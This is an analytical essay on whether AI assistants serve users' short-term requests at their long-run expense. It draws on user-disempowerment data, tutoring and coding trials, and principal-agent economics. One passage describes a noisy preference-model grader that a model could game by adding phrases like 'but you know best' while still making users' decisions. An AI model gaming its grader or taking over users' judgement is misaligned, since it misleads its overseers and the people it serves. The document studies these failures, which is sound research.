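About 1 in 2,100 of the December conversations showed actual distortion of the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 5,600 showed actual distortion of their actions. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret taking advice never tell the assistant. Moderate and severe potential for distortion also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of people were leaving ratings.

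Most of these users asked for what they got, with requests like "what should I do" and "write this for me", and they rarely objected to the result. If someone asks for a message to her ex-partner, sends it and regrets it, the assistant has served a short-sighted wish, or perhaps failed to write what she really meant. If she asks "am I crazy?" about a supposed conspiracy and Claude confirms the conspiracy, it has failed her, assuming she wanted the truth. Readers can rarely tell from a transcript whether the assistant served a short-sighted wish or failed to give the user what she wanted.

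The same uncertainty can affect public decisions. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a forest but has no time to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it, so she has an AI draft her comment. If the draft misstates her view, a council that counts such comments will be misinformed about what its residents want.

### Doing well with help and worse without it

Nobody assigned Claude's users to different assistants, so their conversations can't show how they would have done with another assistant or none. Randomized trials can make that comparison, and two of them measured what people could do after they no longer had help.

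*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, about fifty classes in three grades spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, which looked like ordinary ChatGPT but was instructed to act as a maths tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of answers.

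*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but she would also have wrongly preferred GPT Base to the textbook. So a quick measure can rank two versions of an AI accurately and still mislead people about whether to use AI at all.

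Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. The tool gave them the help they asked for but fell short of what a tutor should do. Random assignment let the researchers measure how each tool affected learning, but not whether a particular student wanted to learn or only wanted the session to end.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning on the job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

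The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it (*p* = 0.01). According to Anthropic's summary, AI saved about two minutes, too little to rule out chance, but everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, a skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

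Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
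| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Using the assistant to understand the work took only a few minutes longer than having it do everything, and people who asked only about concepts scored nearly as well as those who had no AI. But the researchers assigned only who had the assistant, and each person chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. Only two people used the last method, which is far too few to establish that it is the best.

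Shen and Tamkin told all participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat $150, so the assistant did not fail those who handed over their work. Participants who never expected to use Trio again had little reason to learn it, so even calling them short-sighted may be unfair. An employee who will have to maintain the code next year has more reason to learn it, but we can't tell from the trial how many participants saw themselves in that position.

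People without AI also reported learning more, so participants' impressions roughly matched the quiz results. Such impressions are not always accurate. In an earlier METR trial that Quartz (2026) describes, developers using AI believed they had finished their work 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR later found some evidence that newer tools did save time, but considered that evidence unreliable.

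Both learning trials used models that are now old. Shen and Tamkin reasonably guess that the loss would be larger with AI agents that need fewer instructions, because writing a question makes people think about the problem. Their quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the loss would last for years or disappear after a week of practice.

### More code, but not more use of it

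At work, the immediate result is often a number that managers watch. Software companies can count commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). AI has raised both counts a lot, and two studies followed some of what happened next.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the activity of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who had not over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

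Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with this elasticity and equal weights, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort could raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they show how very fast coding can leave the number of finished products almost unchanged.

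The study also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used apps overall. The new apps may still be valuable. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so they may switch from a worse app to a better one without using apps more. Each developer can still gain from AI even if total use stays the same.

Quartz notes other limits. The data cover public code and app marketplaces but not software that companies keep to themselves. Some of the code may also reach users months after it is written, because agents that work on their own only became widely available in mid-2025. If the releases are merely late, the gap will shrink without any change in the AI.

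*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data from inside one company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026.

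A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number for routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

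The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

So far, the company has no clear sign of damage. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works. If Shen and Tamkin's result holds outside their experiment, a company whose staff write and review less code may have few people in five years who can tell when the AI is wrong. The data from He and colleagues end too early to test this.

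The company's developers also chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with her own earlier output and with her coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. Two stricter methods gave much smaller and statistically weaker effects, although He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

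The AI didn't clearly fail anyone in either study. The officer asked for more pull requests and got them, and the GitHub developers got more code. Whether these goals were short-sighted depends on what people hoped to achieve with the code, which activity logs don't record. The evidence fits an AI that is very good at one step of the work and much less helpful with the whole. A city that gave its engineers such an AI might get three times as many drainage designs while the number of people able to judge them grew by 50%.

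### Who asks for the slower kind of help

Assistants can serve people's later interests when somebody designs them to. GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base, so its better results came from the instructions and material that teachers and researchers had added. In a comparison with 274 participants, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found learning gains of 17% with hints from ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Hints written by human tutors produced slightly smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* argues that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if its rules forbid it to give them the answers.

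Training could build in the same restraint. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest on a standard preference model, a reward model trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The 32 answers often included less disempowering ones, so the assistant could already produce them, but the preference model did not reliably score them higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models to directly reward answers that empower users.

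The grader was noisy, and it sometimes accepted advice it would otherwise have rejected because the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best". A model trained on such a grader might learn to add the phrase and keep making people's decisions for them.

It is less clear that people would choose this kind of help. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The participants were paid workers with a task to finish, so they may not resemble people who sign up for a course. But if many people behave this way, a company whose assistant gives hints could lose customers to one whose assistant gives answers, even if customers would learn more from hints.

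A school can avoid this problem by choosing the assistant for its students. GPT Tutor sometimes refused a student's request because adults had decided what she would need later. A council could similarly set up its AI to explain a flood model's assumptions to officials before showing them the result. The officials would probably learn more about floods, but unlike the students, they could switch the setting off whenever they were in a hurry.

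## How human delegates have served long-run goals

People have long relied on delegates they could only partly judge, such as managers who serve shareholders and politicians who serve voters. Most of these delegates are roughly loyal, but the people they serve mainly see short-term results. Unlike the experiments on AI, the decades of research on these arrangements include real delegates making decisions whose effects lasted for years.

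### Paying for the part people can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an agent has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect pupils' curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

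In the model, the employer pays a wage

*w* = α*x* + β,

where *x* is measured performance, α is the reward for each unit of it and β is a fixed salary. The agent works on each task until the reward for a little more effort equals what that effort costs her. When tasks compete for her time, raising the reward for one makes the others more expensive to her.

Suppose a city employs a planner for 40 hours a week and can measure her work on permits but not her work on floods. On a fixed salary she divides her time equally, because too much of either task bores her. Moving *h* hours from floods to permits adds boredom that she dislikes as much as losing *h*²/4 dollars. If the city pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour of permit work, she earns an extra *bh* dollars by moving those hours, and her best choice is *h* = 2*b*. Suppose also that the city needs both kinds of work, so the value of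 her work to the city is the hours on permits multiplied by the hours on floods.

| Bonus per hour of permit work | Hours on permits | Hours on floods | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $3 | 26 | 14 | 364 |
| $5 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A council that looked only at permits would conclude that the $10 bonus had doubled her output.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main version, the agent willingly works up to some limit without a bonus and doesn't care how she divides her time, so even a tiny bonus draws all her effort into the measured task. They proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best wage of this form is a fixed salary, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

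They also found remedies that don't involve measuring more. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker on a bonus and the rest to another on a salary. The city could do this with two AI systems, but deciding whether to permit a house by the river involves both permits and floods. An employer can also let the agent own the asset she might otherwise neglect. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because she also loses money if the restaurant's long-term value falls.

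Suppose instead that the planner wants exactly what the city wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an agent who shares her employer's objective needs no incentive pay. The planner would give 20 hours to each task without anyone checking, as the city hopes an AI aligned in Christiano's sense would.

A loyal planner still has to know what her work is worth. If she wrongly believed that its value was proportional to *p*³*f*, where *p* is hours on permits and *f* is hours on floods, she would spend 30 hours on permits and ten on floods. A planner who didn't care about the city would choose the same hours for a $5 bonus. The loyal planner will probably correct her mistakes about permits, because she hears every week how the permits went, but she may keep her mistakes about floods for her whole career.

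### Managers who give up value to meet a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives from 401 firms about how far they would go to meet an earnings target. If their company looked likely to miss its target for the quarter, 79.9% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

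The executives also considered a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year when the company's capital cost 12%. Taking it would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss. The project was the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that the forecast affected their answers. But the chance was only 52% when the company was going to miss by 50 cents anyway and so had no forecast left to meet, which surprised Graham and colleagues.

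Far fewer executives, 7.9%, would change an accounting assumption to meet the target. The survey took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and one executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounts but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. Closer audits may therefore have led some managers to cut research instead. The city could have the same problem if it audited its AI's inspection reports thoroughly but couldn't judge the AI's choice of what to inspect.

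Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and survey answers may not match what people do. Most respondents also thought they were making the right choice, because missing a target can cause a damaging fall in the share price. If they were right about the market, some of them were loyally serving shareholders who might sell next month, and better-intentioned managers would change little.

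Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched American firms listed on a stock exchange with private firms of similar size in the same industry, assuming that private owners press managers less for quick results. Between 2002 and 2011, the private firms invested an average of 6.8% of their total assets in fixed assets each year, and the listed firms invested 3.7%. When sales growth was ten percentage points higher, private firms invested about an additional 1.2% of their assets and listed firms about an additional 0.3%.

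Private firms might invest more than listed ones because their managers like building empires, so Asker and colleagues checked whether the gap depended on how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news. Listed and private firms responded to new opportunities about equally in industries where prices hardly reacted, and the gap widened as the reaction grew stronger. They also found that companies that listed without raising new money invested less in the five years after listing than in the five years before.

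The results have important limits. The typical firm of either kind invested little in most years, so the gap in averages comes from the years when firms invested heavily. The private firms didn't report research spending separately in their accounts. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities more strongly than the private firms did, so the result may not hold for the companies that matter most to the economy.

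Other researchers have found evidence against the idea that stock markets make companies short-sighted. Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural gas producers responded more to gas prices than private producers did. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan found no gain in productivity among manufacturers that left the stock market, though one might expect a gain if the market had been forcing bad decisions on them. Asker and colleagues think the pressure differs between industries, which would explain the result for gas producers but not the one for manufacturers. Investors also backed Amazon through years of losses and thin profits. The evidence fits a modest bias toward the short term that is stronger in some industries than in others. The bias can be modest because a share price, which the city's flood plan lacks, lets investors reward a distant profit today if they believe in it.

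### Voters, politicians and disasters

Politicians face almost the same problem as the city. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They compared federal spending with votes in the country's 3,141 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election, and each county's vote in the previous election.

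The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness made no detectable difference. Over roughly the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. To value the later cycles too, they assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that preparations lose 6% of their effect each year. Over four years these rates compound to about 17% and 26%, so the total is

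$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

This is an average for the projects the government chose to fund. The next project might do less good, but it would have to be far worse to not be worthwhile.

Voters may be indifferent to preparedness spending for reasons other than impatience. Relief mostly went to individuals as direct payments, while preparedness mostly bought things that whole communities shared. Voters also can't see the damage that would have happened without a levee, and the official who funded it may have left office before the flood. Healy and Malhotra describe these explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

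Later researchers have questioned whether voters are indifferent to disaster prevention. *The politics of disaster prevention* (2026) reports that most Americans support prevention, keep supporting it when they hear arguments against it, and would accept higher taxes or less relief to pay for it. Election results suggested that they vote accordingly. In an earlier survey, described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), the median voter allocated 52% of a hypothetical $100 million to relief and 48% to preparedness. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), the government spent just 3% of its disaster money on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

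If voters want much more preparation than they get, their representatives may be misreading them. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* notes that the public was equally interested in both, but legislators were more willing to spend on relief. An honest AI could help by telling councillors what residents want. It could also help by telling residents what past floods cost, since Anderson and colleagues found that such information can increase support for preparedness.

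Information about floods might not be enough, though. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a model in which fully rational voters keep re-electing politicians they know spend too little on prevention, because voters can't see politicians' motives. A mayor who proposes an expensive levee might want to protect the district or to enrich a friend who builds levees, and voters won't learn which for years. A loyal mayor doesn't solve this problem unless voters can tell she is loyal. The same applies to AI, so a city might gain as much from being able to verify that its AI is aligned as from the alignment itself.

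### Arrangements that protect a distant goal

Some arrangements do protect long-run goals from short-run temptations. In a commitment savings plan, a person limits her own future choices, for example by putting money in an account she can't withdraw from until a set date. She might also agree to put part of each future pay rise straight into her pension. Her take-home pay doesn't fall as her contributions rise, and once the plan starts, she keeps saving unless she acts to stop.

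Independent central banks do something similar for a whole country. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, because this can create jobs quickly and usually raises prices only later. Many governments have therefore given up control of interest rates. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target, but the Bank of England has set the interest rate since 1997. Members of the board of the US Federal Reserve can serve 14-year terms, which are longer than any president can serve. Among rich countries in the 1970s and 1980s, those with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Independence may not be the reason, because voters who strongly dislike inflation may both demand independence and punish governments that let prices rise.

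These arrangements work partly because they protect the delegate from her principal's changes of mood. They also turn the distant goal into something people can check early. A saver can read her balance without anyone having to predict what would make her happy at seventy, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month.

The city could copy this for part of its goal by giving the riverside land to a board with long terms and a legal duty to keep it empty. Inspectors could check the land each year. This method would not help the board decide whether residents in 2080 would rather have higher levees or homes uphill. No monthly figure would show how well the board was fulfilling a duty to "do what future residents would want", so it would be hard to tell whether the board had interpreted that duty well or badly.

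### Successors who want something else

Long terms and legal duties last only as long as later generations keep them. This is value drift, the second failure on Christiano's list. City elections every four years would produce 13 new councils between 2026 and 2080. If each had a 5% chance of selling the riverside land, the chance that none would sell is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. Once people lived on the land, later councils couldn't easily get it back.

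AI may make drift much easier to prevent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI able to do everything people can would make it possible to preserve very detailed descriptions of values and build lasting institutions that act on them. Today, the founders of a trust leave a document, and their successors argue about what it meant. An AI that understood the founders well could answer questions on their behalf long after they died.

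That would help a city council that fears its successors will forget about floods, but a lasting institution can also preserve a mistake. A council in 2026 that was certain about levees could bind later residents who had good reasons to move. Human turnover makes long-run plans unreliable, but it has also been one of the main ways that societies have abandoned bad ones. Preserving the land while leaving its use open would protect the city against forgetful successors without committing them to the council's opinions.

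### Institutions that learn to pursue the number

Christiano's third failure concerns institutions that come to pursue "generalizations" of short-term metrics. The executives in Graham and colleagues' survey show how this could happen. A company that keeps promoting people who meet quarterly targets may end up with leaders who care about meeting targets for its own sake. Those leaders could plan years ahead to meet them, for instance by saving good news to report in a weak year. The company would then be planning for the long run without serving its owners' long-run interests.

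Human institutions rarely pursue a number single-mindedly, because the people in them care about other things. An engineer may refuse to approve a cheap levee even when her manager's bonus depends on it. Christiano wasn't very worried because institutions are weak, but AI could make them stronger. If AI systems replace the engineer and faithfully carry out the manager's instructions, the institution becomes better at meeting its target and loses someone who might have objected. Each AI could be aligned with its manager while the institution became worse at serving the public.

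*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, the systems have less reason to serve people, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. The changes can also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

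Suppose the city gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on residents' wages. If floods drive them out, the council can't pay its bills. If automation reduces wages until data centres on high ground supply 90% of the revenue, the council can neglect the low districts without losing much revenue. Residents can still vote, but they have lost one of their means of pressure, even if the councillors are as honest as before.

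A good reply is that aligned AI advisers would give people help that most of those who gradually lost power in the past did not have. A resident could ask her adviser whether a new tax policy would leave people like her with less influence in twenty years. The adviser could explain the risk, find others who share her concern and help them draft a law while they still have the votes to pass it. This reply is close to the strategy-stealing assumption.

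But a person who notices the danger may still have no individual reason to resist it. If a company keeps human staff to protect people's influence, and its rivals switch to cheaper AI, the company may go out of business. Each owner's aligned adviser might truthfully recommend switching, even though all the owners would prefer that nobody switched. Advisers can help people agree on a common rule, but someone must still enforce it against companies and countries that haven't agreed to it. The reply is therefore stronger for changes that a single government can control than for changes driven by competition between governments.

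### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The planner in the multitask model moves towards permits because she wants the bonus. An aligned AI wants no bonus, but much of the evidence about managers may still apply to it, because its training can also favour permits. Companies train AI systems on measured results and replace the ones that score badly, which can give an AI better skills and information for permits even if it doesn't want a reward. Hubinger gives the example of a faithful AI that is best at raising Google's revenue.

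Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is also harder to use with AI. An employer can pay a human planner a fixed salary because the planner already has skills and some interest in doing the job well. An AI may get much of its skill from training on measured results, so developers can't just remove that reward. They could train the AI on measured tasks and then rely on general instructions and advance approval for the others, as long as its skills carried over.

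Evidence about voters is different because voters are principals and politicians are their delegates. If voters ignore preparedness, a perfectly loyal mayor will neglect it too, and so will a perfectly loyal AI. If instead politicians misread voters, or voters can't trust politicians' motives, better delegates could greatly improve preparedness. Newer surveys make this second explanation more likely than it seemed in 2009.

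AI systems also differ from human delegates in ways that could help the city. The city could test the same AI on thousands of simulated budgets to see whether a quarterly target changed its advice, which it could never do with a finance director. It could also keep one version in use for decades, since the AI would not be promoted, retire or face election. But if that version was wrong about floods, it might give the same bad advice to the council, the land board and the residents' association, whereas three human advisers might disagree.
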